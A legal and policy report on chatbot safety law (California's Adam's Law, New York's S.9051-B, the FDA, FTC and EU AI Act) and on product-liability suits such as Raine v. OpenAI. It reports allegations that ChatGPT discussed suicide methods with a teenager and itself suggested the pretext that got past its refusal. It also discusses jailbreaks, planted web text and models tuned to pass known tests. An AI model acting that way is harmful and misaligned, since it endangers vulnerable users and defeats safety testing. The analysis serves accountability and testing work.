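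Assessors should read the enacted text, because summaries of Adam's Law can be unreliable. GovBuddy's introduction still describes a yearly risk assessment and an annual public report, both from an earlier draft. When a chatbot detects a credible and imminent threat of self-harm, the operator can either notify a linked parent or connect the child directly to a crisis helpline, but Lecher wrote that operators will have to alert parents. If the operator knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot, it must notify a parent where practicable and keep the relevant records for at least three years.

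Adam's Law also seems to leave a six-month gap in protections for minors. It deletes SB 243's special protections for them, including a reminder every three hours to take a break, but most of the replacements don't start until July 2027. If the deletion takes effect in January 2027, as California laws normally do, minors will have neither the old protections nor most of the new ones until July. The crisis protocol for users of all ages remains in force.

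A stricter New York law takes effect on January 1. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, reported that Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on October 28, and LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, noted that this leaves companies little time to prepare. New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) covers almost any AI system that holds a conversation. It bars twelve "unsafe" features, including generating output that promotes or facilitates suicide or self-harm, unless the operator has used an accepted method to establish that the user is an adult.

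Adam's Law requires only reasonable measures against such output, but New York's ban has no such limit. A company might argue that an answer obtained by a jailbreak is not a design "feature". Relying on this argument would be risky, because the penalty is up to $25,000 per violation and a court can order the company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and algorithms trained on it.

The New York law exempts customer service chatbots, but only if they are "unable to respond" on other topics. If a teenager can get a pharmacy's chatbot to discuss self-harm, the pharmacy may lose its exemption. So even a business that doesn't consider its chatbot a companion has a reason to test whether users can get it to discuss other topics.

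### The FDA's line between a device and a wellness product

Under American law, a chatbot is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, mitigate or prevent a disease. Software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle is not a device, and the FDA generally does not regulate low-risk *general wellness* products. For example, a chatbot that suggests a walk to relieve stress is a wellness product, while one that promises to treat depression is a device. Congress also exempted some software that helps clinicians make decisions, but this exemption does not cover software that advises patients.

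The maker's claims largely determine whether a product counts as a medical device. If a user jailbreaks a wellness app into giving a diagnosis, the app does not normally become a device, because the maker never intended that use. Two chatbots with the same model and the same weakness can therefore have very different regulatory duties, with fewer for the company that markets more cautiously. Product liability law, however, also considers foreseeable misuse.

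Medical device makers face something like a test under attack. The maker of an internet-connected device must give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing security vulnerabilities, and FDA guidance recommends penetration testing, in which specialists try to break in. Such testing is better suited to checking how a chatbot handles planted text than how it responds to a person in distress who keeps rephrasing a question. The guidance also doesn't set a maximum rate of dangerous answers.

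On November 6, 2025, the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee met to discuss mental health devices that use generative AI. The FDA had not yet authorized any. The committee considered a hypothetical therapy chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with depression, and versions that people could use without a prescription or that would treat children. Each change removes some supervision, so the FDA would have reason to require more evidence. But the committee only advises the FDA, and the meeting did not create a duty to test.

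### The FTC's power over unfair and deceptive practices

The FTC can act without a chatbot-specific law. A practice is *deceptive* if it misleads reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions, and companies need evidence for factual claims about safety. An operator therefore takes a legal risk if it advertises an untested chatbot as safe for people in crisis. That risk encourages companies to test their chatbots, but also to make weaker safety claims.

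A practice is *unfair* if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. Planted text fits this definition well because customers can't avoid a danger they can't see. The FTC has used its unfairness power against companies with weak computer security, including the hotel group Wyndham after hackers broke into its systems. In 2015, a federal appeals court confirmed that the FTC could use its power this way. In jailbreak cases, a company will argue that the user could have avoided the injury by accepting the chatbot's refusal. That argument is much weaker if the user was a child or suicidal.

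In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they measure, test and monitor the effects of their companion chatbots on children and teenagers. The orders were part of a study and did not accuse any company of breaking the law. In October 2026, the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). A subpoena is only a demand for evidence. State officials can also enforce their own consumer protection laws, and Levy reported that eight states sued OpenAI under such laws that same month.

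### Article 15 and the claim about European rules

The European Union's AI Act requires *high-risk* AI systems to withstand deliberate attacks. This contradicts Lee and colleagues, who tested hidden promotions of thalidomide and other unsafe treatments and argued that European rules lack such adversarial requirements. Under Article 15, high-risk systems must be resilient against attempts by unauthorized third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The article mentions poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err. Another article requires developers to test high-risk systems against measures and thresholds that they set in advance, and to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse.

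A health chatbot usually counts as high-risk if it is a medical device that an outside body must assess before sale. Under the EU's medical device rules, this generally includes software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment. The pharmacy's chatbot is probably a device, and therefore high-risk, if the pharmacy intends it to tell individual customers which tablet suits them given their other medicines, but probably not if it only explains what pollen is. The Act also lists some high-risk uses directly, including the triage of emergency patients. An ordinary companion chatbot is unlikely to fit either category.

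Still, Lee and colleagues have a point about the protection patients have today. Amendments in 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, a medical chatbot in Europe has to meet the general information security requirements in the medical device rules, which do not mention prompt injection.

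Article 15 also sets no pass mark, so a company could choose a lenient threshold and document it carefully. The phrase "unauthorised third parties" clearly describes a stranger who plants text, but it poorly describes a user who is allowed to type anything. Jailbreaks by users fit better under foreseeable misuse.

Since August 2025, the Act has required developers of the most powerful general models to conduct adversarial testing for *systemic* risks, which affect society on a large scale. A developer could meet much of this duty by testing whether a model helps with biological weapons, without learning whether it will approve a dangerous combination of medicines. The claim is therefore wrong about the law as written, but largely right that no European rule yet requires an operator to run adversarial tests on a health chatbot and meet a fixed standard.

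### Who would test, and what would count as passing

Several proposals would add such a duty, while others rely on lawsuits, bans or voluntary tests.

| Proposal | Who tests | What counts as passing | What follows failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming before clinical use | The developer or an outside team | A limit that a regulator would have to set | No clinical use until the maker fixes the problem |
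| Federal duty of care for minors | The company, which publishes the results | Reasonable care | Lawsuits |
| AI LEAD Act | Nobody in particular | No test | Product liability claims |
| GUARD Act | Nobody, apart from checks on age | No access for minors | Fines |
| MLCommons jailbreak benchmark | An industry consortium | A small drop in safety under attack, with no legal pass mark | A poor result |
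| Audits under Adam's Law | An independent auditor | Policies that meet the law and that staff follow | Possible action by the state |
| Retesting after updates | The operator | No worse than before, and within the original limit | Withdrawal of the update |

**Compulsory red-teaming before clinical use** is the strictest of these, and Lee and colleagues favor such testing. A regulator could model its limits on the two-part test for child-resistant packaging, but it would also have to define "clinical use". Customers use the pharmacy's chatbot outside a clinic to decide what to take. A rule that applied only to hospitals would leave them out and cover patients who already have a professional nearby.

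A **duty of care** is more flexible. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) proposes that Congress require chatbot companies to prevent and reduce reasonably foreseeable harm to minors. Companies would have to test for dangers to children and publish the results, and courts would decide whether they had taken enough care. The advocacy group argues that such a law would likely have led OpenAI to catch the missing crisis referrals in ChatGPT for Teens. This is doubtful, because OpenAI already runs many such tests and disagreed with Common Sense Media partly about how to test the product. If each company can choose its own test, a duty to publish results won't resolve such disputes.

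Two bills introduced in the US Senate in 2025 take other approaches. The AI LEAD Act, from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products and let injured people and government lawyers sue over defective designs. The GUARD Act, from Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would ban AI companions for minors and require age checks. As introduced, it would also impose criminal fines of up to $100,000 on companies that knowingly or recklessly offer chatbots that encourage suicide or self-harm. Neither bill appears to have become law. On November 30, Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote that no federal law specifically requires chatbot companies to test for or guard against harm to children.

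The AI LEAD Act would encourage testing indirectly, because a company with good results would be easier to defend. The GUARD Act would do little for adults, who are most of the people asking about medicines.

**MLCommons' jailbreak benchmark** measures how far a model's safety score falls when testers add jailbreaks to hazardous requests. MLCommons, a consortium that develops shared tests for AI systems, published the first version in October 2025. Text models lost about 20 percentage points on average. The hazards include suicide and self-harm, as well as specialized advice on subjects such as health, but a buyer would need the results for those two categories rather than the overall average.

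A grade for how much a chatbot's safety drops under attack can mislead a buyer who looks at nothing else. Suppose one chatbot answers safely 95% of the time in ordinary use and 75% under attack, while another goes from 70% to 65%. The second has a much smaller drop but is more dangerous in both conditions. Measuring the drop helps a developer see how much its safeguards depend on users not trying to get around them. A regulator should also set a minimum level of safety under attack.

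### Audits, retesting and incident reports

Adam's Law has the most detailed audit rules of the laws discussed here. The first audit is due by January 2029, or before launch for chatbots released later, and then every two years. An operator needs an extra audit before a substantial modification if its own assessment shows an increased risk to children. Under the text published by CalMatters (2026), the operator sends a summary to the attorney general and posts a shorter one online. The attorney general can obtain the full report for cause but must keep it confidential.

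The auditor checks whether the operator has suitable policies and follows them, and describes the operator's tests of its safeguards. The auditor does not have to attack the chatbot. An operator could therefore have orderly records and a sound audit while its chatbot still answered a harmful request on its tenth rephrasing. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one, and injured children can sue over some violations.

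A California Legislature analysis of an earlier draft described a yearly public report on common failings and a process for researchers to study anonymized audit data. The enacted law contains neither, which is a loss because they would have let outside researchers compare companies without testing each one from scratch.

Audits every two years are also too slow to catch a problem caused by a recent update. OpenAI's published scores showed one model improving on mental health and its successor losing part of that improvement within weeks. Adam's Law addresses this by requiring a new risk assessment whenever an update "materially changes" a chatbot's functionality or performance. But the operator decides which changes are material, and it may not know until it has tested the update.

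A better trigger for retesting would be any change to the model, system prompt, sources or filters. The operator could run a short, fixed set of attacks after each change and repeat the full test if the results got worse. A change of ownership should also trigger retesting. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October, and Americans for Responsible Innovation expects its technology to remain in use under license. Whoever runs it next will have different filters and staff, so the old test results may no longer apply.

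Incident reporting catches failures that testers did not foresee. Medical device manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries to the FDA, usually within 30 days. No similar federal duty applies to wellness chatbots. Starting in July 2027, Adam's Law requires operators to accept reports from the public, and the attorney general must open a complaints system by 2028. But operators do not have to send the reports they receive to the state. If they did, officials could notice when several products built on the same model fail in the same way. Reports should omit the wording of attacks and anything that identifies the user.

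Finally, outside testers need legal protection. Terms of use often forbid jailbreaks, so a company can close a tester's account or threaten a lawsuit. Since 2022, the US Department of Justice has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research under the federal computer crime law. But companies can still sue, and the policy was written with security flaws in mind, not bad medical advice. A safe harbor law could protect testers who use invented patients, stay out of other people's accounts, warn the company before publishing and withhold dangerous details. It would have to exclude anyone who demands payment for silence. Such a law would let outsiders check whether a company's own results are credible, though it would not set a standard for chatbots to pass.

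### Objections to compulsory testing

Testing a chatbot once takes a modest amount of clinicians' time. A small company that runs 30 scenarios 300 times each produces 9,000 conversations, and clinicians who read one in ten, at five minutes each, need 75 hours. Repeating the whole test for monthly product updates would take 900 hours a year, which a start-up may not be able to afford. Shorter retests or shared results would reduce those hours. Adam's Law lets an operator cover comparable chatbots with one assessment and reuse an assessment from another law if it has a similar scope and effect.

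Adam's Law also exempts operators with less than $500 million in yearly revenue from audits until 2032. This helps small companies but leaves their users less protected, even though a bad answer is just as dangerous to them. It also exempts many of the less guarded products that people may turn to when a large company's chatbot refuses. The exemption would be better if it depended on what the product does and how many people use it, because a small company can have many vulnerable users.

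Business groups had wider concerns. In April, the California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026) called the bill an important step in the right direction but opposed that month's version unless lawmakers amended it.

A second problem is that companies may train their models to pass the test. A developer that knows the questions can teach a model to refuse those exact jailbreaks but leave it open to slightly different ones. Testers can respond by keeping some questions secret, replacing them regularly and letting human attackers adapt to the model's answers. Adam's Law helps a little, since an operator that relied only on public benchmarks must justify running no other evaluations. None of these measures removes the problem completely, which is another reason to combine tests with incident reports.

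In the United States, companies can also object on free speech grounds, and this objection is strongest against laws that ban particular kinds of speech. New York's list of unsafe features includes flattery and statements framed as the chatbot's personal opinions, and a court may ask why the state should decide whether a chatbot can compliment a 17-year-old's essay. A duty to test is easier to defend, but a court can still block it. In 2024, a federal appeals court blocked a California rule that made online companies assess whether their services could expose children to harmful content, because it forced them to give opinions on controversial speech. A state can reduce this risk by requiring measurements instead of opinions, such as how often a chatbot gave a crisis referral when clinicians had agreed that one was necessary.

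The most practical objection is that state laws conflict. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counted nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states in 2026. A company can often follow the strictest rule everywhere, but this does not work for safety notes like OpenAI's, which depend on remembering earlier conversations. Adam's Law exempts information necessary for a child's safety from its limits on memory. New York's new law treats the use of a minor's health information from any previous session as an unsafe feature, with no exception for a crisis. An operator could therefore have to disregard a suicide plan that a New York teenager described the day before. The state's attorney general can make rules under the law and should address this before an operator has to choose between complying and protecting a child.

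A single federal standard would end such conflicts, but it could also replace strong state rules with a weak national one. The federal government has so far focused on removing state rules. According to Nelson Mullins, a December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court on free speech and interstate commerce grounds. An executive order cannot override state law as an act of Congress can, so operators should prepare for the state deadlines in January and July unless a court blocks them.

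## Deciding who is responsible after an injury

A company can comply with all these rules and still face a lawsuit when somebody gets hurt. The court then has to decide whether the chatbot is a product, whether its design was defective, whether the maker should have foreseen what the user did, whether the chatbot caused the harm, and whether any immunity protects the company. *Raine v. OpenAI* raises all five questions, but no court appears to have ruled on any of them there, so most of what follows about the case is one side's allegation.

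### The Raine family's claims and OpenAI's answer

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide on April 11, 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. They claim defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence, as well as wrongful death and a violation of California's unfair competition law.

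The *First Amended Complaint*, written by the family's lawyers at Edelson PC, alleges that ChatGPT became Adam's closest confidant, discouraged him from opening up to his mother and discussed methods of suicide in detail. It also alleges that ChatGPT's memory had recorded his age, and that OpenAI's monitoring software flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but never stopped a conversation.

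The complaint also blames two changes to OpenAI's written rules for its models. Until May 2024, the rules required ChatGPT to refuse requests for self-harm content. The rules that replaced them instructed it to let users feel heard and not to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, OpenAI allegedly moved self-harm from its list of forbidden content to a section that called for extra care. The newer rules still prohibited the model from encouraging or enabling self-harm, so OpenAI can argue that any harmful answers broke its rules. That argument might help OpenAI against a claim of recklessness, but strict liability depends on how the product behaved.

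In its November 2025 court answer, OpenAI said ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and did not cause his death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). Particle.news's *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen’s Suicide* lists lack of causation, misuse, Adam's own fault and Section 230, a federal immunity for internet companies, among OpenAI's defenses. The company also cited its terms of use, which require parental consent for users under 18 and forbid questions about self-harm.

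In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objected that the original complaint quoted selected parts of the chats. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal, and in December the family chose to keep only some of them sealed. Until a court examines the full transcripts, neither side's selection shows how typical the quoted exchanges were.

### Product or service

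Strict liability applies to products, which gives OpenAI a reason to call ChatGPT a service. Its court filings describe a "software based service", and this description would decide the matter if a court accepted it, according to The National Law Review. But the Raines also claim negligence, which applies to services, so accepting the description would not settle the whole case.

Negligence would be harder to prove, however, and the family could also be barred from using some evidence. California doesn't let juries treat a later safety improvement as proof of negligence, but since a 1974 decision it has allowed such evidence in strict liability cases. If ChatGPT is a product, the parental controls OpenAI introduced after the lawsuit could help the family show that a safer design was possible.

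The best-known ruling on this question comes from a federal court in Florida. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the maker of the companion chatbot app Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that he had become addicted to the app. In May 2025, the court considered whether the app was a product or a service, according to Winston & Strawn. Judge Anne Conway let the product claims proceed because they concerned the app's design features. She also declined to rule that the app's output counts as speech, according to the Daily Journal.

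Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* cites the ruling as evidence that courts are becoming more willing to treat software as a product. A slide presentation from George Mason University (2026) repeats a journalist's description of the ruling as AI's "Big Tobacco Moment". That description is too strong for a decision by one trial judge on whether a case could continue, and California's courts don't have to follow it.

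Conway's reasoning suits claims about a safeguard that weakens during a long conversation, because that is a design feature. It is harder to apply to one allegation in a lawsuit over Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. The suit alleges that ChatGPT introduced him to dark philosophical ideas without being asked. OpenAI could object that this complaint is about ideas, which product law does not usually cover. The family's claim that ChatGPT kept talking after he expressed suicidal thoughts avoids much of that objection.

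### A defect in the design

Under California's risk-utility test, OpenAI would have to justify ChatGPT's design once the Raines showed that the design was a substantial factor in Adam's death.

The family proposes a safer design in the original complaint, Edelson PC and Tech Justice Law Project's *Complaint* (2025). ChatGPT already refused requests for copyrighted text, and the family says OpenAI could have used the same technology to end conversations about suicide. This makes a good case that the design was feasible, but OpenAI would surely object that ending the conversation might leave a desperate teenager with nobody to talk to. The family would have a stronger argument for a chatbot that continued to offer support but withheld suicide methods whatever reason the user gave. OpenAI's own rules seem to have aimed at something similar.

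The jury must consider whether the alternative was feasible when the company made the product. In the 2026 comparison of six platforms, Claude and ChatGPT resisted hostile system prompts, which shows that safer designs exist now. But that study tested disinformation and came a year too late for this case. Schoene and Canca's 2025 test is more relevant because it used chatbots from around the time of Adam's death and a user who had stated suicidal intent. Two of the six systems, including the free version of ChatGPT, passed both scripts. Two scripts are thin evidence, but the results make it harder to argue that nobody could have built a more resistant chatbot.

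The family can also use the consumer-expectation test. According to Justia's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability*, the jury may first have to decide whether ordinary consumers can form minimum safety expectations about the product. Consumers probably have no expectation about how many times a chatbot should refuse a rephrased question, but most parents would expect a homework helper not to explain suicide methods to a 16-year-old who has said he wants to die.

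For the warning claim, the jury would have to find that the danger was known or knowable at the time, that ordinary consumers would not have recognized it, and that the missing warning contributed to the harm. On August 26, 2025, the day the Raines sued, OpenAI publicly acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations and wrote that it had learned this "over time". The family needs evidence that OpenAI knew or could have known this before April, and that Adam's parents would have acted on a warning.

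### Misuse as a defense

California's civil jury instructions, known as CACI, cover product misuse in instruction 1245. In the version reproduced in CLM's *California Product Liability Resources*, the company must prove that someone misused or modified the product after it left the company's possession. It must also prove that the misuse was "so highly extraordinary that it was not reasonably foreseeable", and should therefore count as the sole cause of the harm. CACI's editors revise the instructions, so an expert should quote the current edition.

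The misuse defense sometimes succeeds. In *Perez v. VAS* (2010), which Justia reproduces, a man injured by a rewinding machine lost because the trial court found that his unforeseeable use of it was the only cause of his injury. Less extreme misuse can still reduce the award, according to Justia's *CACI No. 1207A. Strict Liability* (2009).

| What the jury finds about the user's conduct | Effect on the claim |
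|---|---|
| Foreseeable, and reasonably careful for that person | None |
| Careless, and a substantial factor in the harm | The award falls in proportion to the user's fault |
| Unforeseeable, and the sole cause of the harm | The claim fails |

OpenAI will have difficulty proving that Adam's conduct was unforeseeable. A clause that forbids self-harm questions and a safeguard against them both show that the company expected users to ask them. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* quotes another clause, under which people use ChatGPT "at your sole risk". That clause adds little to OpenAI's defense, because California courts generally don't let makers contract out of strict liability for injuries to consumers, and because minors can cancel most contracts.

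The chat transcripts should matter more than the terms of use. According to the amended complaint, ChatGPT suggested a kind of purpose that would make Adam's request acceptable, while acknowledging that he might be asking for personal reasons. When it later resisted and offered crisis resources, he claimed such a purpose in one sentence, and it answered. If the full record supports this account, ChatGPT supplied the workaround itself, and a jury could hardly call Adam's use of it extraordinary.

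The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, goes further, saying in Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) that OpenAI is blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". That is an exaggeration, because OpenAI has rules against enabling self-harm. But a design defect claim doesn't require showing that ChatGPT was programmed to act this way, since a safeguard can be defective even if its makers meant it to work.

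OpenAI's best argument is for a reduced award. A jury might assign Adam some of the fault if the transcripts show that he repeatedly and deliberately disguised his purpose over many weeks. But California courts compare a minor's conduct with that of a reasonably careful child of the same age, intelligence and experience. The jury would also have to decide how much care to expect from someone in a suicidal crisis, given that the safeguard was meant for people in that condition.

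Getting around a safeguard can show both that the user was at fault and that the safeguard was weak. The effort it took is probably the best guide to which matters more. An attack that takes a researcher a week to devise shows very little about how the safeguard works in ordinary use. But the safeguard is weak if a teenager who has sent months of messages about suicide can get past it with one sentence.

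### Victims who never used the chatbot

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. His family alleges that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions. Adams cannot be blamed for any misuse of the chatbot by her son, so OpenAI would have to argue that his crime relieves the company of responsibility for her death.

Under CACI 432, which covers this argument, the company must prove that the third party acted after it did, that a reasonable person would consider the third party's conduct highly unusual, that the company had no reason to expect that conduct, and that the resulting harm was different in kind from what the company's own conduct could be expected to cause. Homicide is an unusual response to a chatbot, but if the logs showed a specific, growing fear of his mother, OpenAI would find it harder to prove that it had no reason to expect violence.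 Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that, in another case, the company denies that it could have known what a gunman at Florida State University planned or that it had a duty to warn anyone.

The same instruction would apply if a stranger planted a false dose on a web page and the pharmacy's chatbot repeated it. The pharmacy would probably fail on at least two of the four points. Security researchers have warned about planted text for years, and a dangerous answer is the kind of harm to expect from a medicines chatbot with weak safeguards.

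A customer could sue both the pharmacy and the company that developed the model, because California's strict liability applies to distributors and sellers as well as manufacturers. The two companies could then argue over how to divide the liability.

### Whether the chatbot caused the harm

The Raines have to prove that ChatGPT's design was a substantial factor in Adam's death, not that it was the only cause. OpenAI points out that he reported having suicidal thoughts several years before he used ChatGPT. He also told the chatbot that he had repeatedly reached out to people in his life, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). These facts are relevant but don't defeat the claim on their own, because a product can make an existing danger worse and crisis safeguards are meant for people already at risk.

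The company's figure of more than 100 referrals also proves less than it seems to, because giving a hotline number and then dangerous detail is still a failure. The court therefore needs to know what ChatGPT wrote after each referral. The complaint counts 1,275 mentions of suicide by ChatGPT and 213 by Adam, but these totals can also mislead because they might include messages urging him to stay alive.

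The order of events is better evidence. The complaint alleges that Adam's first attempt, in March 2025, followed what ChatGPT had told him, and that flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April. ChatGPT may have made his condition worse, or his worsening condition may have led him to write more. To separate these explanations, an expert would have to compare the transcripts with his medical history, his other internet use and what his family and friends saw, and consider what he would have done if ChatGPT had withheld the information.

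American courts have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own independent act, which ends the responsibility of anyone who contributed to it earlier. California makes exceptions, for example when the defendant's negligence caused an impulse that the person couldn't control. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the California Supreme Court held that church counselors had no duty to refer a suicidal young man to a mental health professional. OpenAI could cite *Nally* against the claim that it should have summoned help. The case is much less useful against the allegation that ChatGPT supplied dangerous information, because that allegation is about causing harm rather than failing to help.

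### Section 230 and the machine as a culprit

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, prevents courts from treating an internet service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. For example, it protects a forum from being sued as the author of its users' posts. Houston Harbaugh's *Intellectual Property Litigation, Protection, and AI Legal Matters* considers whether a developer can claim this protection for AI-generated text.

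Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told the Daily Journal that OpenAI cannot claim immunity under Section 230 because it is itself the publisher of ChatGPT's output. This is the more natural reading, since the law treats anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating information as one of its providers, and Adam did not write ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI could argue that the answers drew on his prompts and on text by other people. But an answer that combines such material into new advice for one person has little in common with a forum post.

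The immunity is more plausible for planted text. If the pharmacy's chatbot quoted a stranger's page word for word and named its source, the pharmacy could argue that somebody else provided the information. That defense would be weaker if the chatbot rewrote the page as its own recommendation. An operator shouldn't design its product around this distinction, though, because a customer could still argue that the defect was the failure to screen the page.

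Under California's AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A University of San Diego letter supporting the bill said the bill clarified what even its opponents agreed the law should be. A company can still blame the user or an outsider, so the law does not settle the dispute over misuse.

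### The coordinated cases and the suits of October 2026

The Raines' lawsuit is now part of a larger proceeding, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP 5431). Reports give different numbers of cases, but San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), dated February 3, lists twelve. Eight were in the original request, and the court added four. It left out a thirteenth because nobody had shown that the parties received proper notice. OpenAI supported coordinating the cases, while the Raines and the bank representing Suzanne Adams's estate opposed it. The order also paused challenges to the complaints until a coordinating judge took over.

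By December 1, the proceeding had grown to 33 cases before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The parties were still arguing over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, and no court appears to have published a ruling on whether the complaints are legally sufficient. An expert should therefore not cite any of these cases as proof that ChatGPT is or isn't defective.

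Soelberg's estate has a separate case in federal court, which OpenAI argued should not go ahead alongside the state lawsuit over the mother's death. Judge Richard Seeborg rejected that argument on April 13, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. His decision lets two courts consider the same deaths, but it did not settle whether ChatGPT contributed to them.

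*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes 13 new complaints filed on October 13 and 14. Four are injury suits in San Francisco, including the Habib case, and the lawyers expect these to join the coordinated proceeding. Another is a proposed class action over children's data. The attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed the other eight.

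The Habib case may be harder for OpenAI to defend on one point, because the company cannot say it was unaware of the problem. Mathias died about eight months after OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken. But OpenAI had updated its models by then, and the family will need evidence about the version he used.

The states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming without good grounds that its products were safe. They generally don't have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular person's death, which avoids the hardest question in the Raine case. They also point out in their complaints that some of ChatGPT's guardrails are easy to get around. A workaround that OpenAI can cite in an injury case as evidence of the user's fault becomes evidence that its safety claims were false when the case is about those claims.

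### Character.AI's settlement and bankruptcy

The parties in Garcia's case against Character.AI settled in January 2026, so no jury will decide her claims and no appeals court reviewed Conway's ruling. Nobody established whether the app was defective or caused her son's death. A settlement is not an admission of either. Companies also settle to avoid the cost of a trial or to keep internal documents out of public view.

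Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October. In the United States, a bankruptcy filing normally halts lawsuits against the company, and people with injury claims must seek payment alongside its other creditors. They may receive only part of what a court would have awarded. They can still pursue other defendants, which is one reason it mattered that Garcia also sued Google, an investor in Character.AI. A company that buys the technology out of bankruptcy can often avoid the old claims, but it would be responsible for injuries caused by its own version of the chatbot.

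The bankruptcy is a warning to businesses that build on someone else's model. If the pharmacy's supplier goes bankrupt, an injured customer may be able to sue only the pharmacy. Before signing a contract, the pharmacy should check whether the supplier has insurance that covers AI-related injuries, and whether the pharmacy would still get the test results and logs if the supplier closed.

### Medical advice without manipulation

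Two lawsuits from 2026 concern ordinary health advice, and neither appears to allege that anyone manipulated the chatbot. In one, a Florida pastor says ChatGPT gave him dangerous and inaccurate advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance. According to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, he alleges that the advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in a lung artery. The other lawsuit concerns tapering epilepsy medicine.

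If no one manipulated the chatbot, the misuse defense has almost no basis. OpenAI knows that people ask ChatGPT about symptoms and promotes that use, so it can't be highly extraordinary. The company could still argue that the user was careless to trust the answer, since it tells people in its terms not to rely on ChatGPT as their only source of truth. That argument might reduce an award, but it becomes weaker as a company advertises its chatbot more heavily for health.

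These plaintiffs also can't point to a barrier that someone got past, so OpenAI's free speech arguments will probably be stronger.

Causation and reliance are still difficult to prove. The patient has to show that they read the advice, acted on it, would otherwise have acted differently, and would then have avoided the injury. Suppose a patient had a 60% chance of going to the hospital if the chatbot had recommended it, and treatment at that point had an 80% chance of preventing the injury. Each step is more likely than not, but the chance of both is only 48%. The company's expert would combine the figures this way, although a jury might not.

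Each step requires different evidence. The chat log records what the patient asked and what the chatbot recommended. Messages to relatives, canceled appointments and pharmacy records can show whether the patient acted on it. Doctors have to estimate what earlier care, or staying on the medicine, would have achieved. In the epilepsy case, a court would also need to know whether the patient might have had seizures on the full dose.

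An injured patient could also sue for professional negligence. Epstein Becker Green describes *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, filed in March 2026, in which an insurer accuses ChatGPT of practicing law without a license and treats OpenAI as a service provider with professional duties. The patient could make the same argument about medicine. If it succeeded, calling ChatGPT a service could expose OpenAI to a doctor's standard of care, although courts may hesitate to apply that standard to a company that has never claimed to be a doctor.

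### Records to keep before anything goes wrong

Most of these disputes depend on records that someone has to create before an injury. An assessor should check that the company can produce the following:

| Record | What it can help to establish |
|---|---|
| The full input and output, with the model version, system prompt, retrieved pages and filter results | Whether the chatbot erred, the user coaxed it or someone planted the advice |
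| Test results, with the scenarios, number of runs and product version | How likely the danger was, and how much effort a workaround took |
| Known failures and outside reports, with dates and responses | When the company knew, and whether it should have warned people |
| Rejected alternatives, with their expected benefits, costs and side effects | Whether a safer design was feasible and worth having |
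| The warnings and terms that the user saw | Whether the warning was adequate and the user careless |

Companies should keep chat logs for at least as long as people can sue. California generally allows two years for an injury or death claim, or longer if the person could not have discovered the cause at once. For an injured minor, the period usually starts at 18. Keeping every conversation for that long would create a serious privacy risk. A company can reduce that risk by encrypting the logs, limiting who can open them, and deleting them on a fixed schedule unless it has reason to expect a claim.

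The company should keep all conversations that a detector flagged and a random sample of those it didn't, and let users or their families ask it to preserve an account. The original Raine complaint alleges that the last picture Adam uploaded, which showed clear preparation for suicide, received a self-harm score of 0%. If that is accurate, keeping only flagged material could erase the best evidence that a detector failed.

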